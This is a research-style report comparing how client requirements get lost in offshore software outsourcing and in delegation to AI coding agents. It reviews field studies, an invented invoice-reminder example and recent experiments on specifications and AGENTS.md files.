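# Requirements Loss in Offshore Software Outsourcing as Evidence about Delegation to AI Agents

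## How a requirement passes from client to developer, or from user to AI agent

Offshore software outsourcing means hiring a company in another country, usually one with lower wages, to build or maintain a program. The hired company is called the vendor. Clients often received software that differed from what they had meant, and researchers have studied the reasons for more than two decades. A requirement is something the finished software must do or a limit it must stay within. A specification is the written statement of requirements given to whoever does the work. Requirements loss is any difference between what the client meant and what the people doing the work worked from.

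People now hand similar work to AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a file editor or a command line. Like outsourcing clients, these users have to explain what they want to a party that doesn't already know. In this report, the delegator is the company or user that wants the work done, and the receiver is the vendor's team or agent that takes it on. Whether the outsourcing research helps people delegate to agents depends on how fundamentally similar the two situations are.

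### Distance and contracts

*Outsourcing in Global Software Development* (Looi and Szepan, 2026) describes a typical case of offshore outsourcing, in which a US firm contracts with a vendor in Argentina or India. Such firms want to lower costs, find skills they cannot easily hire at home, and add developers quickly. Looi and Szepan classify vendors up to five hours' time difference away as nearshore and the rest as farshore, because the overlap in the working day limits how much the two sides can work together in real time.

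*Revisiting the Global Software Engineering Terminology* (Tell, Giuffrida and Shah, 2013) defines outsourcing as delegating a task to an external company, wherever that company is, and offshoring as having the work done in a different country from the client. A bank that opens its own programming office abroad is offshoring without outsourcing. Distributed development is the broadest term and covers any software work split between sites, whether within one company or across several.

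Two sites of one company can have all the problems of distance, language and time zones without a contract between separate businesses, each with its own profits to protect. A contract therefore cannot explain a loss that also occurs between two offices of the same firm. The distance does not have to be great, either. Tell and colleagues cite an older finding by Allen that people more than 30 metres apart communicated about as often as people kilometres apart.

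Where there is a contract, it usually takes one of two forms. Under a fixed-price contract, the vendor completes a defined project for a set sum and bears the cost of any overrun. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for the vendor's work at an agreed rate and so bears that cost instead. Gopal and Koka explain in *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance* that both forms leave gaps because working out every contingency in advance would cost too much.

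The form of contract also affects how much anyone writes down. *Ex post adaptations and hybrid contracts in software development services* (Fink, Lichtenstein and Wyss, 2013) reports that the parties commonly write a very detailed specification only for a fixed-price contract, since they need to agree on the content before they can agree on the price. In time-and-materials work, they start from a loose specification and settle the details during development. Fink and colleagues examined 270 contracts at one large international bank and found that about a third were variants of these two forms, such as a fixed price with no changes allowed or daily rates up to a price cap. The ordinary fixed-price contract did allow changes, through a set procedure that adjusted the specification and the price together.

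### One requirement, five ways to lose it

Take an invented example. The head of accounts at a wholesale company wants the billing system to "send a reminder when an invoice is overdue". She has three rules in mind that she does not mention, because everyone in her department already follows them:

- An invoice that the customer disputes gets no reminder.
- The days that make an invoice overdue are working days.
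- A customer with several overdue invoices gets one reminder covering all of them.

These rules are client-specific knowledge. They belong to this company's way of doing business, and a developer cannot arrive at them through programming skill.

The head of accounts tells an analyst what she wants, and the analyst writes a specification. The analyst sends it to the vendor, where a team lead splits it into tasks. A developer writes the code for one task and a tester checks the result. Each transfer of the work and its description from one party to another is a handoff, and the requirement can be distorted or partly lost at any of them.

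Suppose first that the head of accounts never mentions disputes and the analyst never asks about them. The rule is then *omitted* from the specification, so even a careful reader will not find it there.

The analyst does ask when the reminder should go out, and writes "five days after the due date". That is *ambiguous* because it could mean calendar days or working days. If an invoice is due on a Friday, the reminder could go out the following Wednesday or the following Friday.

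The rule about one reminder per customer is in the document in plain words. The developer skims the line, *misreads* it, and builds what their last client wanted, which was a separate message for every invoice.

Suppose the analyst does remember to mention the disputed invoices to the team lead on a call. The lead understands and intends to add the rule to the developer's task, but never does. A requirement that the receiver had and then dropped is *forgotten*. Finally, suppose the head of accounts decides halfway through the project to give customers ten days instead of five, and nobody updates the document. The developer follows the document exactly, but the requirement in it is *out of date*.

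The tester will probably catch the misreading by comparing the software with the specification. The tester will miss the omitted rule and the old number of days, because the software matches the specification on both. The ambiguous sentence will also get through if the tester happens to count days the way the developer did. The last check is the acceptance test, which checks that the delivered software does what the client required, but it helps only if someone on the client's side thinks to try a disputed invoice. Otherwise the company learns of the problem when a customer complains.

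The contract then determines how the repair is billed. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for the extra hours spent adding the dispute rule. Under a fixed-price contract, the rule is a change to the specification, which the vendor may charge for, and the two companies may well argue over whether a competent developer should have known that nobody chases a disputed invoice.

### The same request to an AI agent

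Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that a coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that feeds the model information and runs its tool calls. A tool is a function that the harness makes available to the model, such as one that runs a terminal command. The model keeps nothing between calls to it, so the harness resends the earlier messages each time to make the conversation appear continuous.

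*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) lists Claude Code, Gemini CLI and others as having the same core loop.

Suppose the head of accounts types her sentence about overdue invoices into an agent of this kind, running in the folder that holds the billing system's code. Her sentence is a small part of what the model receives. The harness first assembles the general instructions supplied with the agent, a list of available tools, and a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. It then adds the standing instructions from the user's files, a short description of the working environment, and finally her request.

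A team can use those standing instructions, or project files, to record what an agent should know about its work. In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic suggests adding a fact when a new teammate would also need it, or when the user repeats a correction typed in the previous session.

The model then produces either a request for a tool call or a final message. For the invoice job, it would likely first request a search of the code for where due dates are stored. The harness runs the search, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times. Eventually the model writes a routine that looks for unpaid invoices every morning. The model then runs the existing tests and ends with a message that reminders are now in place. The delivery is that message together with the changed code. Bolin notes that the last message can also be a question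 to the user. If it requests missing information or permission before the work continues, it is a clarifying question, which the analyst and the developer could also have asked.

All five kinds of loss can happen here. The three rules are not in the prompt, so they are omitted unless somebody put them into a project file. The agent, like a human developer, may find in the code that an invoice can have the status "disputed", but neither could learn from the status what the accounts department does about it. "Overdue" is as ambiguous as before, and a model can misread a clear line about one reminder per customer.

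Forgetting works differently because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task may fill it. Codex handles this by compaction. When the conversation passes a certain length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, and the agent continues from that. A rule about disputed invoices that the head of accounts mentioned in her third message survives only if the shorter version includes it. Part of that version is encrypted, so she cannot simply read it to check. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found only one agent that validates its own compaction. That agent, Google's Gemini CLI, gives the model an extra turn to look for critical information that the summary lost. A rule in a project file is probably more likely to survive than one typed in passing, since Claude Code reloads most of its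 startup content after compaction, according to Anthropic's documentation.

A project file can also become outdated. If it still contains the five-day rule months after the company moved to ten days, an agent that loads the file at the start of every session will get the wrong number each time. Stack Overflow's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* (2026) warns against piling old tickets and acceptance criteria into an agent's context, and recommends giving a specification an expiry date.

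The route from the head of accounts to the code is shorter with an AI agent than it was with the vendor, because there is no analyst or team lead in between. It can grow longer if the agent passes part of the job to a second agent and gets back only a summary. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) accordingly allows the delegator to be either a human or an AI.

### The comparison and its limits

Practitioners have compared delegating to AI agents with outsourcing. *The GPU Is the New Bangalore*, a post on the software developer Oren Eini's blog, says that offshoring worked for companies that could specify clearly what they wanted and check what they got. It recommends the same habits for agents: precise specifications, delivery in stages, and a person who really reads the code. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at a business school, makes a broader comparison in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI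 superpower*. He groups software requirements documents with film directors' shot lists and the Marines' five-paragraph orders as "attempts to get what's in one person's head into someone else's actions", and reports that such documents work remarkably well as prompts.

Delegators specify work differently for a person than for an AI. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 16 professionals wrote a specification for the same long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. They gave the colleague goals and room to explore, but gave the AI step-by-step instructions, background material and compulsory check-ins because they expected it to take requests literally and to push ahead when it should stop. The specifications were never run, so the study is evidence of what experienced users believe about agents, but not of whether the agents needed all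 that detail.

In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (July 2026), the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis discussed how delegating to AI agents resembles delegating to employees and suppliers, and how it differs. In all three cases, the delegator must specify the result, grant the authority needed and no more, monitor progress, verify the output and stay accountable for it. As a warning from outsourcing, he cited Boeing's 787 airliner, which was nearly three years late after the company spread major sections of the aircraft across suppliers and weakened its ability to see and fix problems.

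Outsourcing and delegation to an AI agent differ mostly in the receiver of the requirement. Agents work so fast that a small misunderstanding can become thousands of consistent errors. Companies train employees and trust them with more as they learn, but an agent does not normally develop in this way, reliably remember past work or become committed to the organisation. Spinellis also thinks an agent is unlikely to hesitate, object, or notice that a formally correct instruction makes no sense in the organisation that gave it.

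Spinellis argues from cases and general experience and does not measure agents, so these points are best read as claims to check. The point about memory depends partly on the harness, since a project file brings back whatever the team wrote down, but not the unwritten knowledge that a developer with a year on the wholesaler's account would have. The point about objecting is also unsettled, because nothing in the loop that Bolin describes stops a model from asking about disputed invoices. Some of the contrast is with long-serving employees, and an offshore developer in the first month of a contract lacks the client's history and habits, as the agent does.

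A finding about human teams carries over to agents only if the mechanism that produced it is also present in agents, so each finding has to be checked separately, even when the results look the same. For example, a vendor's developer and an agent may both break a rule against sending reminders for disputed invoices, the developer because a fixed price made it costly to stop and ask, and the agent because a summary left out the rule. A different contract might prevent the developer's mistake but would not prevent the agent's. If both made the mistake because they had never been told the rule, the mechanism is shared, and a remedy that worked on the vendor is at least worth trying on the agent.

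The test takes some care to apply to findings about time zones. Looi and Szepan surveyed 80 customers and found fewer communication problems with vendors in nearby time zones. This may be relevant to agents even though they answer at any hour. If distant vendors cause trouble because questions arise while nobody on the client's side is awake to answer them, then a user who leaves an agent running overnight has the same problem.

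## Where distributed and outsourced projects lost requirements

A project can lose a client's intent before anyone writes it down, in the wording of the specification, in how someone reads the specification, or after a change. In the billing example, some intent was lost at each of these points.

Studies of real projects describe all four, and people who favour quite different remedies accept most of their findings. The evidence varies in kind. Some researchers sat in on meetings or compared test reports with the specification, so they could observe a loss. Others asked developers and managers what had gone wrong, so they collected opinions about loss. Those opinions may well be right, but in one outsourced project, researchers checked such an opinion issue by issue and found it mostly wrong.

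### Before anyone writes it down

*A field study of the software design process for large systems* (Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe, 1988) is the best-known early study, though it was not about offshoring. It drew on interviews with people on 17 large projects at nine companies and found three problems that hurt productivity and quality: too few people on a project knew the field the software was for, requirements changed and conflicted, and communication between groups got stuck or broke down.

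The shortage of knowledge matters most at this step, because a designer who doesn't know how people will use a system cannot tell what the client has left unsaid. Johnson's *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems* quotes the paper as finding that designers needed scenarios of the system in use, but that "these scenarios were too seldom passed from the customer to the developer". On about a third of the projects, one engineer who knew the field unusually well had remarkable control over the direction and outcome. Most of these projects were military systems that took hundreds of people five years or more, so the study is a poor guide to how often a small web project would have the same trouble.

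Damian and Zowghi's *RE challenges in multi-site software development organisations* (2003) describes a similar gap in a company with headquarters in the United States and offices on several continents. About 120 developers in Australia and New Zealand worked on each release of its product. Damian spent seven months at the Sydney site, reading documents and observing requirements meetings. The study also draws on interviews with 24 people at nine sites.

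The developers had almost no direct contact with customers. Four product managers in the US collected customers' requests and represented them in negotiations over what to build. Field support staff dealt with users and knew their requirements in detail, but took no part in the negotiations. Requests therefore tended to reach the developers in Sydney without the reasons behind them. This was a serious problem because most new features were changes to old ones, and the developers could not visit customers to see how they used the current version. One field manager said he would have set up a plan for customer visits if the engineers had been closer.

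Distance made the visits impractical, but the company's process did not require users to help specify anything, so it might have had a similar gap even with everyone in one building.

### In the document

Ambiguous wording is often blamed for project failures, but few researchers have checked whether it causes them. *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (de Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010) checks this for one outsourced project, which it does not describe as offshore. A contractor was building a data-processing system for a fixed price. The work took more than 40,000 hours against an estimate of 10,000, and the project was cancelled in May 2009 after an independent test team found over 100 blocking issues. The contractor was convinced that ambiguous requirements had caused many of them.

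The specification was ambiguous. De Bruijn and Dekkers sampled 102 of its 279 requirements and gave them to three experienced professionals from outside the project, who each wrote down what they thought each requirement meant. The three agreed on the meaning of only 36.

The researchers then looked for the cause of 40 issues, out of 109 that were blocking or urgent and concerned the requirements. They picked five of the 40 because these looked like cases of ambiguity and chose the other 35 at random, so the sample leaned towards the contractor's explanation. The causes were as follows:

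| Cause of the issue | Number of issues |
|---|---|
| The contractor accepted that the software was wrong | 27 |
| The specification had no matching requirement | 5 |
| The feature existed but the testers had not found it | 3 |
| Nobody could reproduce the problem | 3 |
| The testers were asking for a new feature | 1 |
| The requirement was ambiguous | 1 |

The one ambiguous requirement was that batch jobs finish "within a reasonable time frame". Speeding them up took about 550 hours, or 2 per cent of the overrun.

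Missing requirements caused more trouble than ambiguous ones, and probably more than the table shows. De Bruijn and Dekkers re-examined 13 of the 27 issues that the contractor had accepted as errors and found that nine of the 13 had no requirement behind them. The contractor had accepted those nine because the testers' comments seemed reasonable. Together with the five missing requirements and the one new feature, that makes at least 15 of the 40 issues in which the testers wanted something the specification did not contain. The number of these that were requirements loss is less clear, because some were comments on design choices the client had left to the contractor, and the issue reports don't show what the client had originally wanted.

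The low count for ambiguity also needs careful interpretation, because the contractor knew from the start that the specification was unclear. It held workshops with the client, for which the budget allowed 180 hours, and wrote an elaborate design. The single issue is therefore the harm that remained after much clarification, and the project's records do not show how much of the overrun was spent on clarifying. De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that a visibly poor specification prompts people to find out what it means, and that ambiguity may do more damage in a document everyone believes to be good. They did not test this, but it would explain why so many ambiguous requirements caused so few failures.

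### In reading it

A reader can settle on one meaning of a requirement without noticing another. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) warn that customers and developers may disagree about a requirement without knowing it. Neither side then has a reason to ask what the other meant.

One requirement in the Dutch specification in de Bruijn and Dekkers's study called for an overview of old and new values with "difference percentages". All three outside professionals read this as the change from old to new in per cent, but the requirement did not say which value to divide by. If a price goes up from 80 to 100, the difference is 25 per cent of the old price and 20 per cent of the new one. Developers may agree on a reading only because they have the same training, and the client may still have meant something else.

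In the multi-site company, the developers and the American managers used "shall" and "will" differently in requirements, which led to misunderstandings when they wrote and checked the specification. Email did not help much with these problems. One person told Damian and Zowghi that "you may type two pages of an answer" to a requirement and still address the wrong problem.

At the same company, the managers found it hard to take in the many detailed requirements that the developers had written without them. The managers had first sent a marketing document with too little detail for the developers to estimate from, so the developers held weekly sessions in Sydney to work out the technical requirements for each feature. They then sent the resulting specification to the US for review. The managers had not attended the sessions, mainly because of the time difference. All the developers said that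 the managers' knowledge of the business would have saved them time spent guessing what a requirement meant or why it was there.

The specification was supposed to help the two sides agree, but it failed. When Damian and Zowghi wrote up the study, the company was still negotiating the release's feature list, six months past the deadline. It is uncertain how much of the delay came from misreading, since the two sides also distrusted each other and had conflicting interests. The developers' managers, for example, sometimes kept their estimates vague because they feared scrutiny.

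### After a change

A client may change a requirement even after everyone has understood it. In *Managing Requirements Change the Informal Way*, Hussain, Zowghi and colleagues (2016) studied such changes at a US-based vendor whose development team was in Pakistan. The vendor was extending a web information system for a US client. The researchers conducted 17 interviews, observed meetings, and examined project documents, including logs with about a hundred change requests.

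The vendor's formal procedure required a request form and approval for each change, but many changes bypassed it. The vendor's chief executive, who was in the US with the client, spoke for the client and, according to one manager, asked for changes every two or three days. The developers did not feel able to refuse their own chief executive. They also tended to skip the procedure for changes that took less than about five hours or affected only the look of a screen. The development manager did not count anything as a change if it came up while the team was still working out the requirements and design.

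The official requirements workbook was supposed to hold every requirement, but it held 95, an estimated 20 per cent of the total. The others could still be in a design document or a developer's head, so they were not necessarily lost to the project. They were lost to people who had not been in the conversations where they were agreed. In a typical case, the chief executive agreed a change with the development manager, who noted it on paper and told a developer the next day. The developer changed the software, but nobody told the testers, who noticed a screen behaving differently and reported a bug.

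In the billing example, the client knew the new number of days but the developer worked from the old one. Here, the developer had the current requirement and the tester had the old one, so the software was right and the bug report was wrong. The developers and testers still had to spend time finding that out, which caused some ill feeling. Six of the eight staff who discussed the design documents said that they did not have time to keep them up to date.

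A company can lose requirements without hiring a vendor. Bjarnason's *Integrated Requirements Engineering* (2013) includes a 2011 study, conducted with Krzysztof Wnuk and Björn Regnell, of an embedded systems company with about 5,000 employees. A major release of its software had 60 to 80 new features and 700 to 1,000 requirements for them. One department wrote the requirements, a second wrote the software, and a third built and tested products that used it. The researchers interviewed nine people from these departments and later asked seven others about the results.

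The testers worked from the specification, but the developers often changed what they were building without telling the department that maintained the specification. The testers then filed error reports that the developers rejected because the software was meant to work that way. A system test manager said that these rejections became more common late in a project. The leader of one requirements team said that, unless he kept checking, the developers quite often built something different from what his team had specified. The information he had given customers about coming features was also "often completely wrong".

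Two interviewees identified the start of programming as a particularly bad point, when responsibility passed to people who knew little about the requirements and more or less ignored them from then on. This is closer to forgetting the requirements than to working from an outdated document, since they were still there for anyone who looked.

Bjarnason and her co-authors group the causes under the size of the product and organisation, people's weak understanding of each other's jobs, missing contact between roles at certain stages, and unclear overall goals. The interviewees did not support all four equally. One disagreed that goals were unclear, and three said that communication was good in some teams and poor in others. The researchers also started with a list of suspected causes, based on one author's experience at the company. They asked about any that an interviewee did not bring up, and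 agreement with such a question is weaker evidence than a complaint that someone volunteers.

### What distance adds

Distance does not explain several of these problems. Before offshoring became common, large projects already had too few people who understood the client's field. An ambiguous sentence is equally unclear to a developer in the same office. The testers in Pakistan did not hear about changes even though they were in the same country and time zone as the developers.

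For each problem they found, Damian and Zowghi asked whether it would have been different if the people had worked in one place. They concluded that distance had made existing problems worse, chiefly by removing casual conversation and limiting the hours in which people could talk. Developers at the same site could settle a question about a requirement by walking over to someone's desk, while a small question to the US could take days of email. The American managers also worked at separate sites, but they did not complain of delay with each other and would discuss requirements for two or three hours at a stretch.

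The researchers found no sign of the same trouble among the developers, though they had expected it because some team leaders lived in New Zealand while their teams were in Australia. These developers had been with the company for a long time, knew the system very well, had visited the main site, and spoke or wrote to each other every day. The time difference was also small. Their only complaint, a minor one, was that they could not share a whiteboard drawing during an unplanned discussion.

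So distance seems to do little harm to requirements when people already know the work and each other. The comparison with the New Zealanders doesn't show that the time difference caused the trouble with the US, because the Americans also had a different job. The Australians and New Zealanders were all developers, whereas the Americans were product managers, with different pressures and a different idea of what a requirement should contain. Some of the misunderstanding would probably have occurred even if they had all worked in the same office.

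### Few counts and many interviews

The main weakness of this literature is that hardly anyone counts lost requirements. Researchers mostly interview the people involved, and some of the best-known accounts of offshore outsourcing come from the vendors themselves. Bhat, Gupta and Murthy (2006) based *Overcoming Requirements Engineering Challenges* on their experience at Infosys, a large Indian vendor. They consider requirements work the most critical phase of a project and essential to its success.

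*A Framework to Address Communication Issues during Requirements Engineering Process* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2018) summarises what appears to be the same article as nine case studies of poor communication and conflict in offshore projects, with remedies that concern people, process and technology. Vendor staff see such problems first-hand, which gives their account some weight, but they see the client's intent only from the outside, and their employer has an interest in who gets the blame. Their cases can show that a problem occurs in offshore work, but not how often.

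Iqbal and colleagues list 32 communication problems in outsourced requirements work. They took 27 from earlier publications and found the other five through a questionnaire of practitioners and follow-up interviews with 12 of them. Two of these five arise before the requirements are written: analysts claim to know what users want without talking to them, and requirements are based on supposition. The list is useful for knowing what to look for, but it doesn't measure how many requirements a typical project loses in this way.

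In 2017, Daniel Méndez Fernández and colleagues reported on the NaPiRE ("Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering") surveys, with answers from 228 companies in ten countries. Respondents named incomplete or hidden requirements more often than any other problem, which fits the finding that missing requirements outnumbered ambiguous ones in the cancelled Dutch project. The surveys cover software work in general, so they also suggest that missing requirements are not peculiar to outsourcing. But they measure how many respondents consider something a problem, not how many requirements went missing.

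Other figures measure things that may be related to requirements loss, but not the loss itself. Stapel, Knauss and colleagues (2011), in *FLOW Mapping*, cite a literature review in which communication was the challenge that researchers studying distributed projects addressed most often. Iqbal and colleagues cite an estimate that a fifth of outsourcing contracts are cancelled within the first year, but a client can cancel for reasons unrelated to requirements. Dibbern and colleagues compared six offshored projects by the extra costs to the client, which may include the cost of lost requirements but do not isolate it.

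Interviews also have a more basic limit, which is that people can only report a loss they noticed. If nobody at the wholesale company ever tries a disputed invoice, the head of accounts will tell an interviewer that the billing project went well. People also tend to explain a failure from their own position. In the multi-site company, the Australians often brought up a lack of trust, while the Americans did not see trust as an issue. Damian and Zowghi acknowledge that their study may have captured the Australian developers' difficulties better than those of other sites, because Damian worked alongside the Australians. Hussain and colleagues had little access to the client and relied on the vendor's chief executive for the client's point of view, though he was himself the source of many of the unrecorded changes.

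The Dutch project shows how far one side's explanation can be from the evidence. Had de Bruijn and Dekkers only interviewed the contractor, they would have reported another project sunk by ambiguous requirements. Their count, however, covers only 40 issues from a single failed project. The testers also worked from the original specification, so anything the client meant but left out of that document could appear in the count only if a tester happened to want it too. To count such losses properly, a researcher would need a record of what the client meant that did not depend on the specification, and none of these studies had one.

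## The view that a fuller written specification prevents the loss

In the cancelled Dutch project, missing requirements caused far more trouble than ambiguous ones, and the obvious remedy for a missing requirement is to write it down. On this view, the client's intent is lost because the client never expressed it completely and exactly, so the client should put more work into the specification before anyone starts to build.

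### Direction in place of teaching

The economist Harold Demsetz gave this view a theoretical basis in 1988, though he was writing about firms in general. He argued that it would be wasteful for everyone to learn what everyone else knows. Someone with specialised knowledge can instead direct other people, who act on that knowledge without acquiring it, much as a patient can follow the label on a medicine bottle without studying pharmacology. Conner and Prahalad (1996) developed the point in *A Resource-Based Theory of the Firm*, proposing that the way people organise their cooperation affects the knowledge they apply. When the director's knowledge replaces knowledge that the receiver would otherwise need, the effect is called knowledge substitution.

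The head of accounts could spend a week teaching a developer how her department handles disputes, or a minute writing "send no reminder for an invoice with the status 'disputed'". A developer who has never seen an accounts department can follow that instruction, and if that developer leaves, the next one can read it.

Conner and Prahalad compared work done inside a firm with work bought on the market. They expected substitution mainly inside the firm, where an employee accepts direction as the work goes on. A vendor agrees to a list of deliverables in advance, so the client has to put into one document what a manager would have told an employee day by day. An AI agent is closer to the employee, because the user can redirect it at any time. It also keeps nothing from earlier sessions unless somebody wrote it down, so teaching it has little lasting benefit.

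Directions can substitute for knowledge only if the person giving them knows which ones the work will need. A developer who follows a rule without knowing the reason for it cannot extend it to a case it doesn't cover. The developers in Sydney had this problem when they received customers' requests without the reasons for them.

### Templates, signatures and maturity ratings

Offshore outsourcing projects built this view into their procedures. An analyst filled in a template with standard headings, so that an empty heading would reveal a gap. The client signed the finished document, and the vendor then treated any departure from it as a change request. Having to sign gave the client's staff a reason to read the document closely. Fixed-price contracts also encouraged fuller specifications, because they depend on detailed ones.

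Clients also looked at how a vendor ran its projects. The Capability Maturity Model, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, rates an organisation's software processes from level 1, where people improvise, to level 5, where they measure and keep improving what they do. Even level 2 requires documented requirements and controlled changes. Indian vendors advertised high ratings to foreign clients who could not easily inspect their work. An assessor can check that a vendor follows its procedures, but not that a specification contains what the head of accounts had in mind.

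Gopal, Mukhopadhyay and Krishnan (2002) studied such processes in *The role of software processes and communication in offshore software development*, using data from projects in India. They measured effort, elapsed time and rework. Rework is the closest of the three to requirements loss, and it should fall if better processes prevent the loss. But teams also redo work because a programmer made a mistake or the client changed its mind, so less rework would not prove that the specifications had become more complete. The study also covered communication, which matters because a vendor with careful procedures may also talk to its clients more, and either could explain a better result.

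Mithas, Krishnan and Kemerer, with Narayan Ramasubbu, later studied whether structured processes offset the harm of dispersed work in offshore projects. In their model, processes improve productivity and quality by getting people to learn more. This is almost the reverse of knowledge substitution, in which procedures let people do without learning.

### Specification-driven development and instruction files

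The current version of this view for AI agents is specification-driven development, in which a written specification comes before the code and governs it. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro typically take the user through a specification, a plan and a list of tasks, which the agent then carries out. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found specification files in 73,030 public repositories on GitHub, nearly all added since the start of 2025. They trace the idea back five decades and say it has returned because agents can read specifications in ordinary language, so nobody has to write in a formal notation, and can draft them in minutes.

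Supporters disagree about how far to take this view. Microsoft's *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) recommends structured specifications as the shared source of truth for people and AI. *Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD)* is stricter, requiring that the prompt be corrected before the code when the software turns out wrong. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) goes furthest, treating a 926-word specification as the lasting product and the code as something to regenerate from it. It proposes testing a specification for ambiguity by giving it to two engineers or two models and checking whether their programs behave alike. This test would miss an assumption that both share, such as the one behind "difference percentages" in the Dutch project.

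Thoughtworks' *GitHub Spec Kit* (2026) describes a rival camp that uses minimal structure and relies on agents continuing to improve.

Many teams also direct agents through instruction files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. These mostly cover how to work on the code, so a rule about disputed invoices would be unusual. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of such files, 74 per cent of repositories had rules on code conventions and quality, and 73 per cent had rules on building and delivering the software.

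### When more detail helped

Onagh and Nayebi (2026) tested this view directly in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave each of 72 people trained in requirements one of two small Python tasks to complete with ChatGPT-4o, now an old model. One task was to write a program that suggests meeting times within "typical working hours", which the task description didn't define. A third of the participants began prompting straight away. Another third first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The remaining third filled in a longer template that also asked for conditions that must always hold, things the software must not do, edge cases, and rules for choosing between valid results.

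The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program. Programs written without a specification failed 21.5 tests on average, those written with the short template failed 19.7, and those written with the long template failed 11.4. The long template cut failures by 47 per cent and the short one by only 9 per cent. Only one of the 72 programs passed every test. The three groups differed clearly in a simple comparison, but the long template's advantage was no longer statistically significant in a model that allowed for the task, after correction for multiple comparisons.

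*The Specification Gap* (2026) also supports this view. It covers 51 tasks, each specified at four levels of detail. A single agent passed 88.6 per cent of the tests when given the fullest specification, which named the data structures and gave usage examples, and its pass rate fell with each reduction in detail.

Evidence from working projects is harder to interpret. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) scored the specifications in 114 open-source repositories. Bug fixes made up 11.8 per cent of commits (recorded changes to the code) in the top third by score and 20.4 per cent in the bottom third. But the top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third. Projects with more people may both write better specifications and catch more mistakes, so the better specifications may not be the reason for the smaller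 share of bug fixes.

### When it made no difference

In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) wrote a full specification for each of five bug-fixing tasks, following the Spec Kit pattern, and then removed parts of it. Over 2,700 runs with the Kimi K3 model, no removal measurably changed how often the agent solved the task. Cutting the specification to a bare user story, a short account of what a user needs and why, raised the cost by 29.7 per cent. The agent evidently worked out the missing parts itself, which cost more. Four of the tasks had success rates of 98 per cent or more, which left little room for a fuller specification to help.

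Experiments on instruction files have also found little effect on success. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files, and on 300 tasks from better-known projects. The developers' files raised success by 2.4 per cent on average, which could easily be chance. Model-generated files lowered it slightly, which could also be chance, and raised the cost by at least 20 per cent. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared no file, a file loaded throughout, and reference pages the agent could consult. Claude Code passed 53 per cent of its runs with no file, 56 per cent with the loaded file and 56 per cent with the reference pages. For Codex, the figures were 59, 57 and 53 per cent. With only 17 tasks, the study had a more than 40 per cent chance of missing even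 a 30-point improvement.

The agents did read the files and follow them. In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents used the package tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never when it did not. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code executed the full set an average of 3.7 times per run without the warning and 2.4 times with it.

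These results fit together if a document helps only when it contains something the receiver needs and cannot find elsewhere. One of Smékal's bare user stories already stated nearly the whole requirement, that a certain operation should leave the data types of coordinates unchanged, and the agent could also read the code. In Onagh and Nayebi's tasks, the hidden tests checked rules that appeared nowhere unless the participant thought to write them down. The AGENTS.md experiments could hardly have detected a benefit from client-specific knowledge, because Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote each task description to make it precise and designed the new tests to accept any program that met it. A program that broke an untested house rule in the instruction file would still have passed.

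Writing a specification may also help simply because it makes the writer think. InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* reports small experiments by its author. On simple functions, models succeeded 59 per cent of the time when asked for code alone, 92 per cent when asked to write a specification first, and 95 per cent when asked, as a control, only to reason about edge cases first. On a harder banking task with twenty rules, the specification-first approach raised a weaker model's score by about 21 points and a strong model's by about 2. People may benefit in the same way. Some of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed discovered what they had not yet decided by drafting a specification with an agent.

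### The invoice reminder written out in full

Suppose the head of accounts fills in Onagh and Nayebi's long template. She has learned from the first attempt, so she includes the three rules she left out and the change from five days to ten.

| Heading | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Goal | Remind customers by email when they are late paying, so that staff make fewer calls. |
| Inputs | All invoices, with amount, due date, status and customer account, and the payments recorded against them. |
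| Outputs | One email to the billing contact, listing the number, amount and due date of each overdue invoice. |
| Functional requirements | Check every working day at 7 a.m. An invoice is overdue when ten working days have passed since the due date and any of it is unpaid. Repeat the reminder every five working days. |
| Constraints | Weekends and public holidays in England are not working days. |
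| Invariants | No customer gets more than one reminder on the same day. |
| Negative requirements | Never send a reminder for a disputed invoice. |
| Edge cases | If only some of a customer's overdue invoices are disputed, list the others. If there is no email address, tell the accounts team. |
| Tie-breaking rules | List the oldest invoice first. |

This is a good specification, and a developer or an agent could build from it without a call to the accounts department. It would still go wrong in the first week, because the department also does the following:

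- When a customer's transfer arrives without an invoice number, the money sits in a list of unmatched payments. A clerk looks through that list before chasing anyone.
- If a customer's bank deducts a fee and £4,990 arrives for a £5,000 invoice, the department ignores the difference.
- A chain of builders' merchants has eleven branches with an account each, but its head office pays for all of them and expects one list.
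- The largest customer pays on the last Friday of the month, under an arrangement that the sales director made years ago.

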